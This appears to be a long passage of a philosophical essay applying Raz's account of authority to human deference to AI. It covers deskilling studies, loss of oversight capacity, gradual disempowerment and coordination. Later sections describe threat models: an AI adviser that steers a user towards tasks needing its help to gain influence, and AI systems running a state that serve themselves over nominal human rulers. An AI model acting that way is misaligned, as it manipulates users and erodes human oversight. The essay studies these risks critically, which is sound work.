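Doctors in Poland may have declined much as the first vet did. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in the bowel. Afterwards, the examination date determined whether the system was on, so the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it.

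The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before doctors began using the AI system (795) and the three months after (648). The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. In examinations with the system on, it was 25.3 per cent.

In the later months, the doctors did 2.9 percentage points better with the system than without it. But even with it, they did 3.1 points worse than they had before it arrived, although that difference could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of these systems, because the unaided examinations in those trials may also have been worse than normal.

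The study has serious limits. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine nearly twice as many patients as before. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the result as a "signal", meaning evidence from a single study or from a design open to confounding.

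If the fall was real, a lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their unaided examinations dropped only from 795 to 648. Budzyń and colleagues think people who are used to the system become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor could presumably recover her concentration much faster than a lost skill.

A later trial in Norway fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI system, then with one, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

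| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the system. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the system than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the system away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss may be temporary. They also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline.

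The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland, is within the margin of error.

### Doing the task and catching errors

By deferring, the vet can lose both her ability to read an X-ray and her ability to notice when the system has misread one. People can have either ability without the other. An editor may see that a chapter drags even though she couldn't write a better one. A vet who can still read X-rays well may miss the system's errors because she has stopped looking for them.

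The system gets 25 of every 100 readings wrong. Suppose the vet had checked its readings properly before she lost any skill. If she corrected 15 of the errors and mistakenly changed 5 correct readings, 85 would be right, more than she or the system would manage alone. If she later corrects only 5 errors and still changes 5 correct readings, 75 are right and her checking adds nothing, though the clinic may still record that a vet reviewed every image.

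Losing the ability to read X-rays mostly affects how many she gets right. If she can no longer catch the system's errors, she may also be unable to tell whether it deserves to be followed, which threatens the knowability condition. If a software update made the system much worse at reading puppies' bones, she would once have noticed within weeks. Now she would go on believing that it was the better judge. She would believe this whether or not it was true, and Raz thought that such haphazard belief couldn't support authority.

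Raz's smallest-class rule makes this more awkward. A system loses its authority on puppies only if people can know that it fails there. As the vet gets worse at recognising such failures, fewer of them count against the system, so its authority over her seems to grow. The normal justification thesis also gets easier to satisfy as her judgment declines. Only the knowability condition gets harder to satisfy, so without it, Raz's account would let an authority strengthen its claim to authority by making its subjects worse judges.

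She doesn't have to do all the checking herself, since Raz allows people to rely on what others have found out. A laboratory could test the update on old X-rays of puppies whose injuries later became clear. But where no result ever shows who was right, testers usually have to compare a system's judgments with those of experts, and that comparison is no longer a reliable test if the experts have all been deferring too.

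### Learning with an answer at hand

People who are still learning may never acquire these skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks in Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. One group had access to a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

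The AI group scored 17 per cent lower, and on average it wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain errors in code, though the researchers hadn't planned in advance to compare types of question. The programmers without AI had run into more errors, typically three rather than one, and had to fix them on their own. So the AI group had less practice at the skill it would need to supervise an AI programmer.

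Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the chatbot. The four who had it do all the coding averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two people who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so perhaps the keener programmers asked better questions. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and paid a flat fee, so participants had little reason to learn Trio properly.

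*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews larger experiments with mixed results. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, a chatbot based on GPT-4 improved scores on maths practice by 48 per cent, but the students who used it scored 17 per cent lower than the control group on a later exam without it. For another group, a version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127 per cent and did no detectable harm to exam results.

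In a trial of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that those with access to an assistant did better on a later unaided test. The average participant with access scored higher than about 61 per cent of the control group, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had asked for finished text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

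Fan concludes that no one can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because the experiments are small and the large records of chatbot use don't show what people can do without a chatbot. The experiments do give good reason not to judge learning by assisted work, because a student in Bastani's trial who looked only at her practice scores would have thought she was learning faster than before.

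### Mental arithmetic

People have long lost skills to tools, usually without much harm. Few shopkeepers can add figures as fast as their grandparents could, but their tills make fewer mistakes than their grandparents did. If the vet's loss of skill is like this, she can stop worrying about it.

The comparison with arithmetic works under four conditions:

- The tool does better than the person would have done if she had kept practising, and not just better than she does now.
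- It is available when she needs it, or she can safely wait until it is.
- Somebody can still tell when it goes wrong.
- She doesn't need the skill for anything else.

A till meets all of these conditions. It meets the third even when the shopkeeper types £410 for a bag of apples instead of £4.10, because she still knows roughly what apples cost. Children are an exception to the fourth, because a child who never learns to multiply will struggle with algebra even with a calculator.

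Shen and Tamkin use a similar example. Accounting software let professionals stop doing raw calculations and spend their time on better bookkeeping and tax strategies, but they were still liable for mistakes, so they had to know enough to find and fix them. An accountant can safely get slower at long division, but she needs to be able to notice when a profit figure looks wrong.

The vet's system fails the first condition because it gets 75 X-rays right and she would have got 80. Suppose a new version gets 95 right, but relying on it would reduce her own accuracy to 60. Deferring would then be better on average unless the system was unavailable more than about 43 per cent of the time. An average can mislead, because a cyberattack might shut down every clinic's software in the same week. But for an ordinary clinic, the occasional outage is a poor reason to refuse such a system.

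As AI systems improve, the first condition will hold for many more skills, but that doesn't mean the third will. Someone who uses a system that is wrong once in 100 cases gets very little practice at noticing errors. While the system stays that accurate, missing errors can hurt her in at most one case in 100. But if it got worse, she would have trouble noticing, so she needs to keep some ability to check it, or someone else has to test it regularly.

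### Practice and blind checks

Lange argues that treating an AI system's output as one reason among others helps preserve users' expertise, because they stay engaged. This is plausible if they form their own opinion. But a vet who sees the system's reading first may think she is weighing it when she is only looking for reasons to agree.

She could instead read some X-rays before seeing the system's answer. Even Raz's pre-emption thesis allows this, because she doesn't have to act on her own reading. She can write down her answer, look at the system's and follow whichever has the better record. If she did this for 10 X-rays a month and each took three minutes, it would take her half an hour a month and cause no extra mistakes.

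It is less clear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors worked unaided almost half the time, and their results still fell. If their problem was concentration, a few weeks entirely without the system might help more than alternate days, but neither study tested this. Mori, who worked on both, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

Blind readings can also show whether her skill is declining, provided that the clinic later learns what was wrong with each dog. But detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent takes about 290 cases before and 290 after. At 10 cases a month, she would need more than two years to collect the second set, and the harm would be done by then. Ten vets who pooled their results could collect it in three months, but they would learn only whether their average accuracy had fallen.

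To test whether she still catches errors, the clinic could slip a few wrong readings into her work, as the researchers did with the doctors in Pakistan, and tell her about them before she treats the animal. This is a more direct test than asking her to read X-rays on her own, because she might do that well and still accept the system's mistakes.

Changing the kind of help the system gives has the best evidence so far, because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. Hints seem to do less harm than solutions, as in Bastani's trial. Fan also describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people improved considerably at empathic communication by practising while an AI system assessed and guided them. But a system can withhold too much help. When Alsaiari and colleagues gave students either direct feedback or prompts to reflect on their work, the odds that students revised it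 were about three times as high with direct feedback. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts.

Some institutions have begun asking people to show that they understand what AI has helped them produce. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires this for every paper submitted to its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies the requirement by saying that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

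Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute recording in which a visible author explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The organisers call their new policies experiments, and it is too early to know whether this one works. An author could read out a script that a chatbot wrote, and viewers can't ask follow-up questions of a recording. Someone could also clearly explain a wrong proof. Still, the rule lets researchers use AI for the part it does well while giving them a reason to learn what it did. An author who has had to explain each main step is also more likely to notice if one doesn't follow.

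## How justified deferrals can add up to abdication

A vet who practised enough to keep all her skills could still end up deciding very little for herself. Suppose she lets an AI system read her patients' X-rays because it reads them better than she ever could. Later she lets other systems choose her pension, her diet, her holidays and her daughter's school. Each time, she checks that the system chooses better than she does and that she has no strong reason to make the choice herself. After ten years, she can hardly think of a decision she made herself, even though she can't identify any deferral that was a mistake.

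Her story can be turned into an argument about Raz's account:

1. Deferring on a matter is justified if it meets Raz's conditions.
2. Whether it meets them depends only on that matter, and not on what else the person has handed over.
3. AI systems could come to meet the conditions on nearly every matter.
4. So a person could defer on nearly everything without any of her deferrals being unjustified.

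If someone who defers on nearly everything has abdicated, then Raz's account seems to permit abdication. The same argument applies to a whole society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes people gradually losing their abilities and agency through delegations that each seem "rational in isolation".

Raz could dispute the third premise, because if someone else chooses the vet's husband, she hasn't chosen him herself. But the vet could keep that decision and a few like it, and still hand over almost everything else.

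Raz would more likely reject the second premise. He says we are not fully ourselves if "agents, automata, or superiors" make too many of our decisions, which is a claim about the total. If he is right, whether the vet should hand over decisions about her holidays depends partly on which decisions she has already handed over. But he gives no rule for how many are too many, or for whether choosing a school counts for more than choosing a hotel.

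His smallest-class rule doesn't limit how many domains the vet can justifiably defer in. It only removes the parts of a domain where an authority is known to fail, and her deferrals about X-rays, her pension and her holidays include no such parts.

Her deferrals could still be worse together than individually in three ways. She may need to make some minimum number of her own decisions. Her deferrals and other people's may together weaken something they all rely on. Or she may let the AI decide what she defers on next.

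### How many decisions one person can give up

Making a decision herself may matter more to the vet when she has fewer decisions left. Suppose it is worth 1 to her while she still makes most of her own decisions, and 5 once she makes hardly any. If a system would improve each decision by 3, she should let it make the early ones and keep the last ones. So the independence condition could limit how many decisions she hands over in total, even if she applies it to one decision at a time, as long as she remembers what she has already given up.

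Oddly, though, she then keeps whichever decisions the systems learned to make last. If software for choosing schools came out before software for choosing hotels, she would give up choosing her daughter's school while still choosing hotels. To avoid this, she has to look at all her decisions together and keep the ones she cares about most.

She may also fail to notice that she is giving up too much. Sharma and colleagues argue that losses that seem innocuous one at a time can compound, because someone who acts on values that aren't hers ends up in situations that reflect those values and has to make her next decision there. They don't think deference is harmful in itself, but some users in the Claude conversations they studied called the system "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic decisions about their daily routines and money. Such users are easy to spot, but a study that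 rates conversations one by one can't detect someone who has handed over most of the decisions in her life through hundreds of ordinary requests.

### A loss that no one person causes

Suppose 1,000 people all use the same AI system and together catch its mistakes. Each gains 10 by deferring to it. But each person who defers stops checking, which reduces the group's ability to oversee the system and lowers everyone's payoff by 0.02, including her own.

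| People who defer | Result for each who defers | Result for each who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 0 |
| **1** | +9.98 | −0.02 |
| **500** | 0 | −10 |
| **All 1,000** | −10 | – |

Each person is 9.98 better off if she defers, whatever the others do. But if everyone defers, each person gains 10 and loses 20, ending up 10 worse off than if nobody had deferred.

Whether these deferrals pass the normal justification thesis depends on which reasons count. If only a person's own interests count, all of them pass. But Raz also counts moral reasons, like the taxpayer's reason to support people who can't work. One person's deferral benefits her by 10 but harms the group by 20 in total, so if she has reason to care about the others as much as herself, even the first deferral fails.

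A small change to the example makes it harder for Raz. Suppose oversight works perfectly until 600 people have stopped checking, then fails completely, and everyone loses 20. Once all 1,000 defer, each is again 10 worse off, but no one person can restore oversight by going back to checking, because the other 999 would still be deferring. Each is now right to go on deferring, even if she cares about everyone equally.

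Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a similar loss. In their model, people need both general knowledge, which they can share, and knowledge of their own situation, and they acquire both through the same effort. For example, someone who studies investments to choose her own pension also learns things about bonds that can help other people. If an AI system recommends a pension, she may get a better one, but she has less reason to study, so the community learns less. If the recommendations are accurate enough, and people cut back their effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. A more accurate adviser can therefore leave people worse off in the long run.

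Acemoglu and colleagues point to falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of their model, puts the decline at 25 per cent but objects that the collapse depends on how readily people cut back their effort, which nobody has measured. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, and this objection is strong now that AI agents have found errors in published mathematical proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues do let AI produce knowledge in an extension of the model. Some general knowledge then survives, but their other conclusions hold unless AI can fully replace what people would have learned.

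Even if AI systems produce plenty of knowledge, somebody has to be able to check them. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) treats society's capacity to do this as a public good that depends on everyone's unaided abilities. In Meng's model, people judge the risk of relying on AI by how often it has recently failed, so they rely on it more after quiet years, while the real danger grows. Someone who starts with an estimate of 10 per cent a year and lowers it by a tenth after every quiet year will estimate the risk at about 3.5 per cent after ten such years.

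Meng's model also assumes that AI is useless to people with no ability of their own, and that AI systems get worse as more people rely on them. Both assumptions are doubtful. In recent years, AI systems have improved quickly while their use has spread. But quiet years could mislead people even if both assumptions are false.

People who rely on the same system also share its errors. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate hiring algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the next name on the same list, whereas a separate adviser would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

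This loss has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that when each firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best achievable. Their proof assumes, roughly, that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a single algorithm could combine the information behind many separate ones, and reports simulations in which such an algorithm did best.

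These results are reassuring about hiring, but not about the 1,000 people. In the hiring models, the advice stays just as good however many firms follow it, whereas the 1,000 people, by deferring, weaken the oversight they all depend on.

### Letting a system decide what to hand over next

The vet might ask an AI system which decisions she should stop making herself. This could be sensible, since the system may know more than she does about where people judge badly. But if she always follows its answer, the system determines which decisions she leaves to it.

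Suppose the AI wrongly concludes that it is good at choosing schools. If the vet still decides what to delegate, she may see that her daughter is unhappy and take the decision back. But if she has also let the AI decide what to delegate, she has to rely on it to notice its own mistake.

Raz's reply to Wolff is also much weaker here. The sailor in fog chose to trust her compass. If another device tells her which instruments to trust, her self-reliance depends on her choice of that device, which she may have made years ago.

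People can lose this decision without agreeing to give it up. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A manager who picks one of three plans has formal authority, but if an AI system chose which three plans to show him, it may have most of the real authority.

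*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how this kind of influence could grow. In each round, a person either follows an adviser or does what she would have done anyway, and the more she uses the adviser, the more likely she becomes to follow it. The adviser can then use its influence to gain more, for instance by steering her towards tasks where she will need its help. The model leaves out people who use advice to make a plan of their own, like a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a different road. An adviser should find it harder to gain this kind of influence over them.

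### Institutions that stop needing people

Even people who keep all their abilities could lose influence if nobody needs their cooperation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why governments and markets serve people as well as they do. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions depend on people's work, taxes and consent. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems do the work, generate the tax revenue and police the streets, those reasons become much weaker, even if everyone can still vote. They compare this to states that live on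 oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that insists on human buyers may lose business to one that automates purchasing, and a government may automate its army because its rivals have. Solving one problem can also make another worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can live without wages, but they then depend on a state that no longer needs them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the argument to public deliberation. It predicts that institutions will treat deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, while people keep their formal rights.

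Raz's conditions could miss this loss, because a deferral can meet the conditions and still leave people less able to resist if the authority later stops serving them.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) asks when humans were ever in control, and doubts that AI systems in different countries would collude against humans. The doubt about collusion misses the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who don't think collusion is needed. The question about control is better, since nobody has ever steered the world economy. But an economy that depends on people has to provide for them, even if nobody steers it.

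In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that would speed up the loss. He argues that protest, political movements and outright conflict could slow or reverse it, and that societies have seldom moved towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička is right that a forecast should include both the feedback and the resistance, but neither he nor Kulveit and colleagues can say which would be stronger.

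The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed criticism. It argues that if people stop earning wages, the income will go to the owners of capital, who are also human. Most people might lose power, but a small group of owners and officials would keep it, and truthful AI advisers could warn that group if it were about to lose it. The post concludes that the convincing versions of the disempowerment argument either require AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power.

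In a reply published with *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter doubts that people who kept formal power would keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, AI systems that run a state might serve the state's interests over those of the people nominally in charge. Another commenter answers that kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it, which is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual loss of power.

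This dispute is mostly about whether the people at the top would lose power too. The vet would have lost hers either way.

### Whether justified parts make a justified whole

Someone could accept that the vet decides almost nothing and deny that anything has gone wrong. Her life is made up of particular decisions, so anyone who objects to how much she defers should be able to name one she ought to take back. But if every deferral is justified, taking back any of them makes things worse. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly says that refusing to hand control to AI systems that reliably serve human interests could be "a grave mistake", given how selfish and incompetent people often are.

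This view is correct when the decisions don't affect one another. If the vet gains 3 by deferring about her pension and 2 by deferring about her diet, and neither changes the value of the other, she gains 5 by doing both. A critic who says she abdicates by doing both has to identify a loss that neither deferral causes on its own.

When deferrals do affect one another, it is unfair to demand that someone name one that should be taken back. None of the 1,000 people would gain by being the only one to resume checking, but they would all gain if everyone did. And to know that it is safe to give AI systems control, somebody has to be able to tell whether those systems still serve human interests, and the 1,000 people no longer can.

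### Keeping the power to take decisions back

Perhaps people can safely defer on anything as long as they can change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, which excludes dependence and temporary delegation.

People can have a legal right to take a decision back without being realistically able to do so. The vet may be free to leave her pension system but have no alternative, because the last human advisers have retired. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares delegating to AI with electing representatives, which leaves citizens in charge only while they can understand, criticise and replace those they elect. Some people must be able to build AI systems, others must be able to interpret them, and those affected must be able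 to challenge them, but not everyone has to be an expert.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which people relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have. In this model, ability grows from any level above zero if people do the work themselves, so only a total loss is permanent. The paper's claim that removing the AI system can't restore a skill that is almost gone therefore overstates the result. Real people can learn even from nothing if they have books and teachers. But training new radiologists takes years, and a hospital whose AI system fails would need them immediately.

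The right to stop deferring also does little good unless people have some way to stop together. If all 1,000 people defer and one of them stops, her result falls from −10 to −19.98, while each of the others gains 0.02.

### Keeping some decisions human

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may do in certain domains. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by getting around it, and countries that accept it may fall behind those that don't.

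People would give up less by reserving only the decisions they need in order to take back the others, such as what to delegate, how to test the systems and when to switch one off. An AI system might make some of these decisions better, too. But a mistake in one of them can prevent people from correcting their other mistakes, which is a good reason for people to keep making these decisions themselves.

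Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making AI advice less accurate so that people still have a reason to learn. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, the policy would start with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. This policy would be very hard to justify to a patient who got worse advice about her medicines because of it. The researchers also find that sharing human knowledge more effectively always makes people better off, and doing so wouldn't require anyone to accept worse advice.

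Meng proposes a tax on AI use instead. If each of the 1,000 people had to pay 19.98 to defer, each would bear the full cost of 20 for her own deferral, and nobody who gained only 10 would defer. Someone who gained 30 still would, and should, because she gains more than the group loses. A ban would stop her too. But the tax would be difficult to set because nobody knows the real figures.

### Reviewing deferrals together

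Once a year, the vet could list the decisions she no longer makes and pick the ten she would most like to make herself. She might then take back the choice of her daughter's school, which she gave up only because the software for it came out early. An AI system could help her draw up the list, but she should pick the ten herself.

Governments could do something similar. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, for example, tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex laws have become. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that when checks are too frequent, people may start approving things without really looking, so a thorough review once a year may be better than a signature every day.

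The 1,000 people could learn from a review that too many of them defer, but none of them could fix that alone. They would need a common rule about who may defer and on what, and someone with the authority to make it.

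## Authority that rests on coordination and not on wisdom

Someone could make a common rule for those 1,000 people without being a better judge than they are. Any of them could think of a workable rule, but they have no way to settle on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes Raz as calling the ability to secure coordination "a major, if not the main, factor" in the legitimacy of governments. If he is right, an AI system might help people act on their reasons without knowing more than they do about anything.

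### Taking charge at an accident

Raz's example is the scene of an accident, where somebody has to take charge. Imagine ten strangers around a crashed car with two injured people inside. Someone must phone for an ambulance, someone must warn oncoming traffic, and someone must press on a wound. If each does what seems best, they may all run to the car, assuming that somebody else has phoned. Then a woman starts pointing at people and giving them jobs.

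The woman directing the strangers knows no more first aid than they do, and several of them could have handed out the jobs just as well. But they are listening to her now, so each stranger will help the injured more by doing the job she gives him than by choosing his own. That is enough to satisfy the normal justification thesis. If a man started shouting different instructions, he would probably make things worse, even if his plan were slightly better.

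Her authority is narrow, and it ends when the ambulance crew arrives. A surgeon who happened to be there needn't follow her instructions about the wound, though he should leave the traffic to whoever she sent to direct it.

The example suits Raz partly because the strangers already have a duty to help. Darwall, who denied that the financial expert had authority, thinks the normal justification thesis is "only plausible at all" where people have background obligations (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A man who wanders off after the woman has told him to phone deserves blame in a way that the investor who buys a boat doesn't.

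Coordination also supports pre-emption better than expertise does. The person pressing on the wound is relying on a man she can't see to phone for help. If he stops to reconsider whether he would be more useful at the car, nobody phones. As Quigley explains it, the coordinating argument for exclusionary reasons is that they let everyone safely assume the others will comply.

### Conventions and divided tasks

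People can solve some coordination problems with nobody in charge. The American philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of how conventions solve them. When a phone call is cut off, both people want exactly one of them to ring back, and it hardly matters which. If the original caller usually does it, each has a reason to keep following that pattern as long as the other does. They need only a salient option, one that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it.

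Critics of Raz use coordination cases, such as driving on the left, against him. A parliament that tells people to drive on the left makes the left the obvious side to choose, but a popular radio presenter might do the same. Drivers then keep left because other drivers do, and they would have the same reason even if parliament had no right to rule. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) argues more generally that the need to solve coordination problems doesn't imply a need for legitimate authority of Raz's kind.

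Raz replies that most political coordination instead requires giving different people different jobs, as the woman at the accident does. To protect a town from floods, some people have to build walls, some have to pay for them, and a farmer may have to let the river cover his fields. No division of these burdens is likely to be so obvious that everyone adopts it without being told.

He also points out that people may not recognise that they need to coordinate. In a 1989 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says he knows his judgement is limited and open to bias, so another person or organisation may be better at telling when there is enough reason for social coordination. The farmer, for example, might sincerely think the town is safe and so see no need to coordinate.

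This is a good reply, but it makes authority depend on better judgement again. Quigley thinks a state needs both, because it would only be an expert without the ability to coordinate, and "a blunt coercive instrument" without better judgement. The accident shows that this is too strong as a general claim, because sometimes anyone can see that people need to coordinate and several plans would work. Quigley's claim is more plausible for states, which have to decide which problems need a common plan.

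### Two roads

A coordinator can also help a group without helping everyone in it. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed a problem of this kind in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel to the same town every morning, by either a ring road or a bridge. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The time over the bridge rises in proportion to the share of drivers who use it, from 30 minutes if half of them do to 60 minutes if all of them do.

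If the drivers choose for themselves, they all take the bridge, since it can never be slower than the ring road. They all then spend 60 minutes. If *s* is the share who take the bridge, the average journey in minutes is

60(1 − *s*) + 60*s*²

This is lowest when *s* is one half, so a coordinator who sends 500 drivers each way cuts the average to 45 minutes. She doesn't have to get it exactly right, since sending 80 per cent of the drivers over the bridge would still cut the average to 50.4 minutes.

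With an even split, the drivers on the bridge save half an hour each, while those on the ring road still take 60 minutes. If one ring-road driver disobeyed and took the bridge, it would have 501 drivers and take 30.06 minutes, so she would save almost half an hour. The split therefore isn't a Lewis convention, under which nobody would gain by departing alone.

If only her own time counts, following the coordinator fails the normal justification thesis for her that morning. Raz also counts her moral reasons, but even with them, her case for obeying is surprisingly weak. By switching to the bridge, she would save herself 29.94 minutes and delay each of the 500 drivers already on it by 3.6 seconds, or 30 minutes in total. Even if she weighed everyone's time equally, staying on the ring road would save only 3.6 seconds overall.

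The harm grows as others copy her. If all 500 switched, they would be back to 60 minutes and would have delayed the other 500 by half an hour each. But that shows only that they shouldn't all switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty for basing a duty to obey the law on what obedience achieves, since one person's obedience usually makes no noticeable difference.

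One answer is the principle of fairness, under which someone who benefits from a reasonably just scheme in which others restrict their own freedom must do her fair share too. But it doesn't obligate a driver whom the coordinator sends to the ring road every day, because she doesn't benefit.

### Taking turns

Taking turns changes this. If each driver takes the ring road on alternate days, she spends 900 minutes travelling in a month of 20 working days instead of 1,200, which saves her five hours. She could still save half an hour by cheating on a slow day, but she would now be benefiting from other people's slow days while refusing her own. Fairness therefore gives her a reason to obey, and because that reason counts under the normal justification thesis, her obedience can satisfy it.

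The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that benefits create such duties so easily. In his example, neighbours take turns entertaining the whole neighbourhood over a loudspeaker. Someone who has enjoyed listening doesn't seem obliged to spend a day running it if he never agreed to the scheme. The driver could similarly say she would have taken the bridge anyway, and nobody asked her if she wanted it quicker. This complaint is weaker if she signed up for a routing service knowing it would sometimes send her the long way. It is also weaker if more is at stake than a shorter commute, for example if ambulances can cross the bridge only while it is half empty.

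Other plans produce the same average as alternating. In the table, Anna stands for half of the drivers and Ben for the other half.

| Plan for 20 working days | Anna's travel time | Ben's travel time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No coordinator** | 1,200 min | 1,200 min | 1,200 min |
| **Anna always takes the ring road** | 1,200 min | 600 min | 900 min |
| **Anna takes it on 15 days, Ben on 5** | 1,050 min | 750 min | 900 min |
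| **They alternate** | 900 min | 900 min | 900 min |

A coordinator who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer any of the last three plans over the others, but by choosing one she decides how 600 minutes of saved time will be divided between Anna and Ben. Under the 15-day plan, Anna still does better than she would without a coordinator, but the principle of fairness requires only that she take her fair share of slow days, presumably ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a tax law may demand more than someone's fair share.

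So a coordinator needs to be fair even where she needs no special knowledge. The woman at the accident needs to be fair too, because she could send the stranger she likes least to stand in the traffic. Fairness may itself require some judgement, because equal turns aren't obviously right if Anna is a nurse late for her shift and Ben is going shopping.

A group can sometimes do without directives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* notes that law can solve some cooperation problems by giving people information or changing their incentives. If drivers had to pay a toll worth 30 minutes of their time to cross the bridge, half of them would take the ring road without anyone telling them to. If the toll money were divided equally among all 1,000, each would gain the value of 15 minutes a day, just as they do by alternating. But somebody would need the right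 to charge the toll and would have to decide who gets the money.

### When power to coordinate seems to create authority

A coordinator can't do much good unless people follow her. Suppose two competing routing apps each have 500 of the drivers. One assigns routes to minimise its users' average time, while the other lets its users choose. The coordinating app does best for its users by sending half of them to the ring road. The bridge then carries 750 drivers and takes 45 minutes. The coordinating app's users average 52.5 minutes, while its rival's users all take 45.

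Both groups do better than before, but the users of the app that does nothing gain twice as much. Many drivers would therefore leave the coordinating app, which could then no longer help anyone. A single app that covered everybody could keep the average at 45, which supports Raz's view that political authority generally depends on people obeying it.

If reach is what lets someone coordinate, an uncomfortable implication is that whoever gets it first, by luck, money or force, may be the only one who can meet Raz's conditions. At the accident, the loudest person might take over from someone calmer who would have organised everyone better. Once most people are following him, each of the others may do best by following him too, and under the normal justification thesis it doesn't matter how he came to be in charge.

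Hershovitz argues in *The Role of Authority* (2011) that being able to play a role isn't enough to establish authority. Quigley would add that a state with evil ends isn't legitimate even if its citizens freely coordinate on them, because its directives don't help them do what they have moral reason to do. Quigley's point answers the worry about wicked plans, but not the worry about a decent plan from someone with no right to impose it.

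The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an even harder case from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would be worse at the job than anyone else they might appoint, and so would slow production. He conforms better to his own reasons by following their orders, so the Nazis seem to have authority over him.

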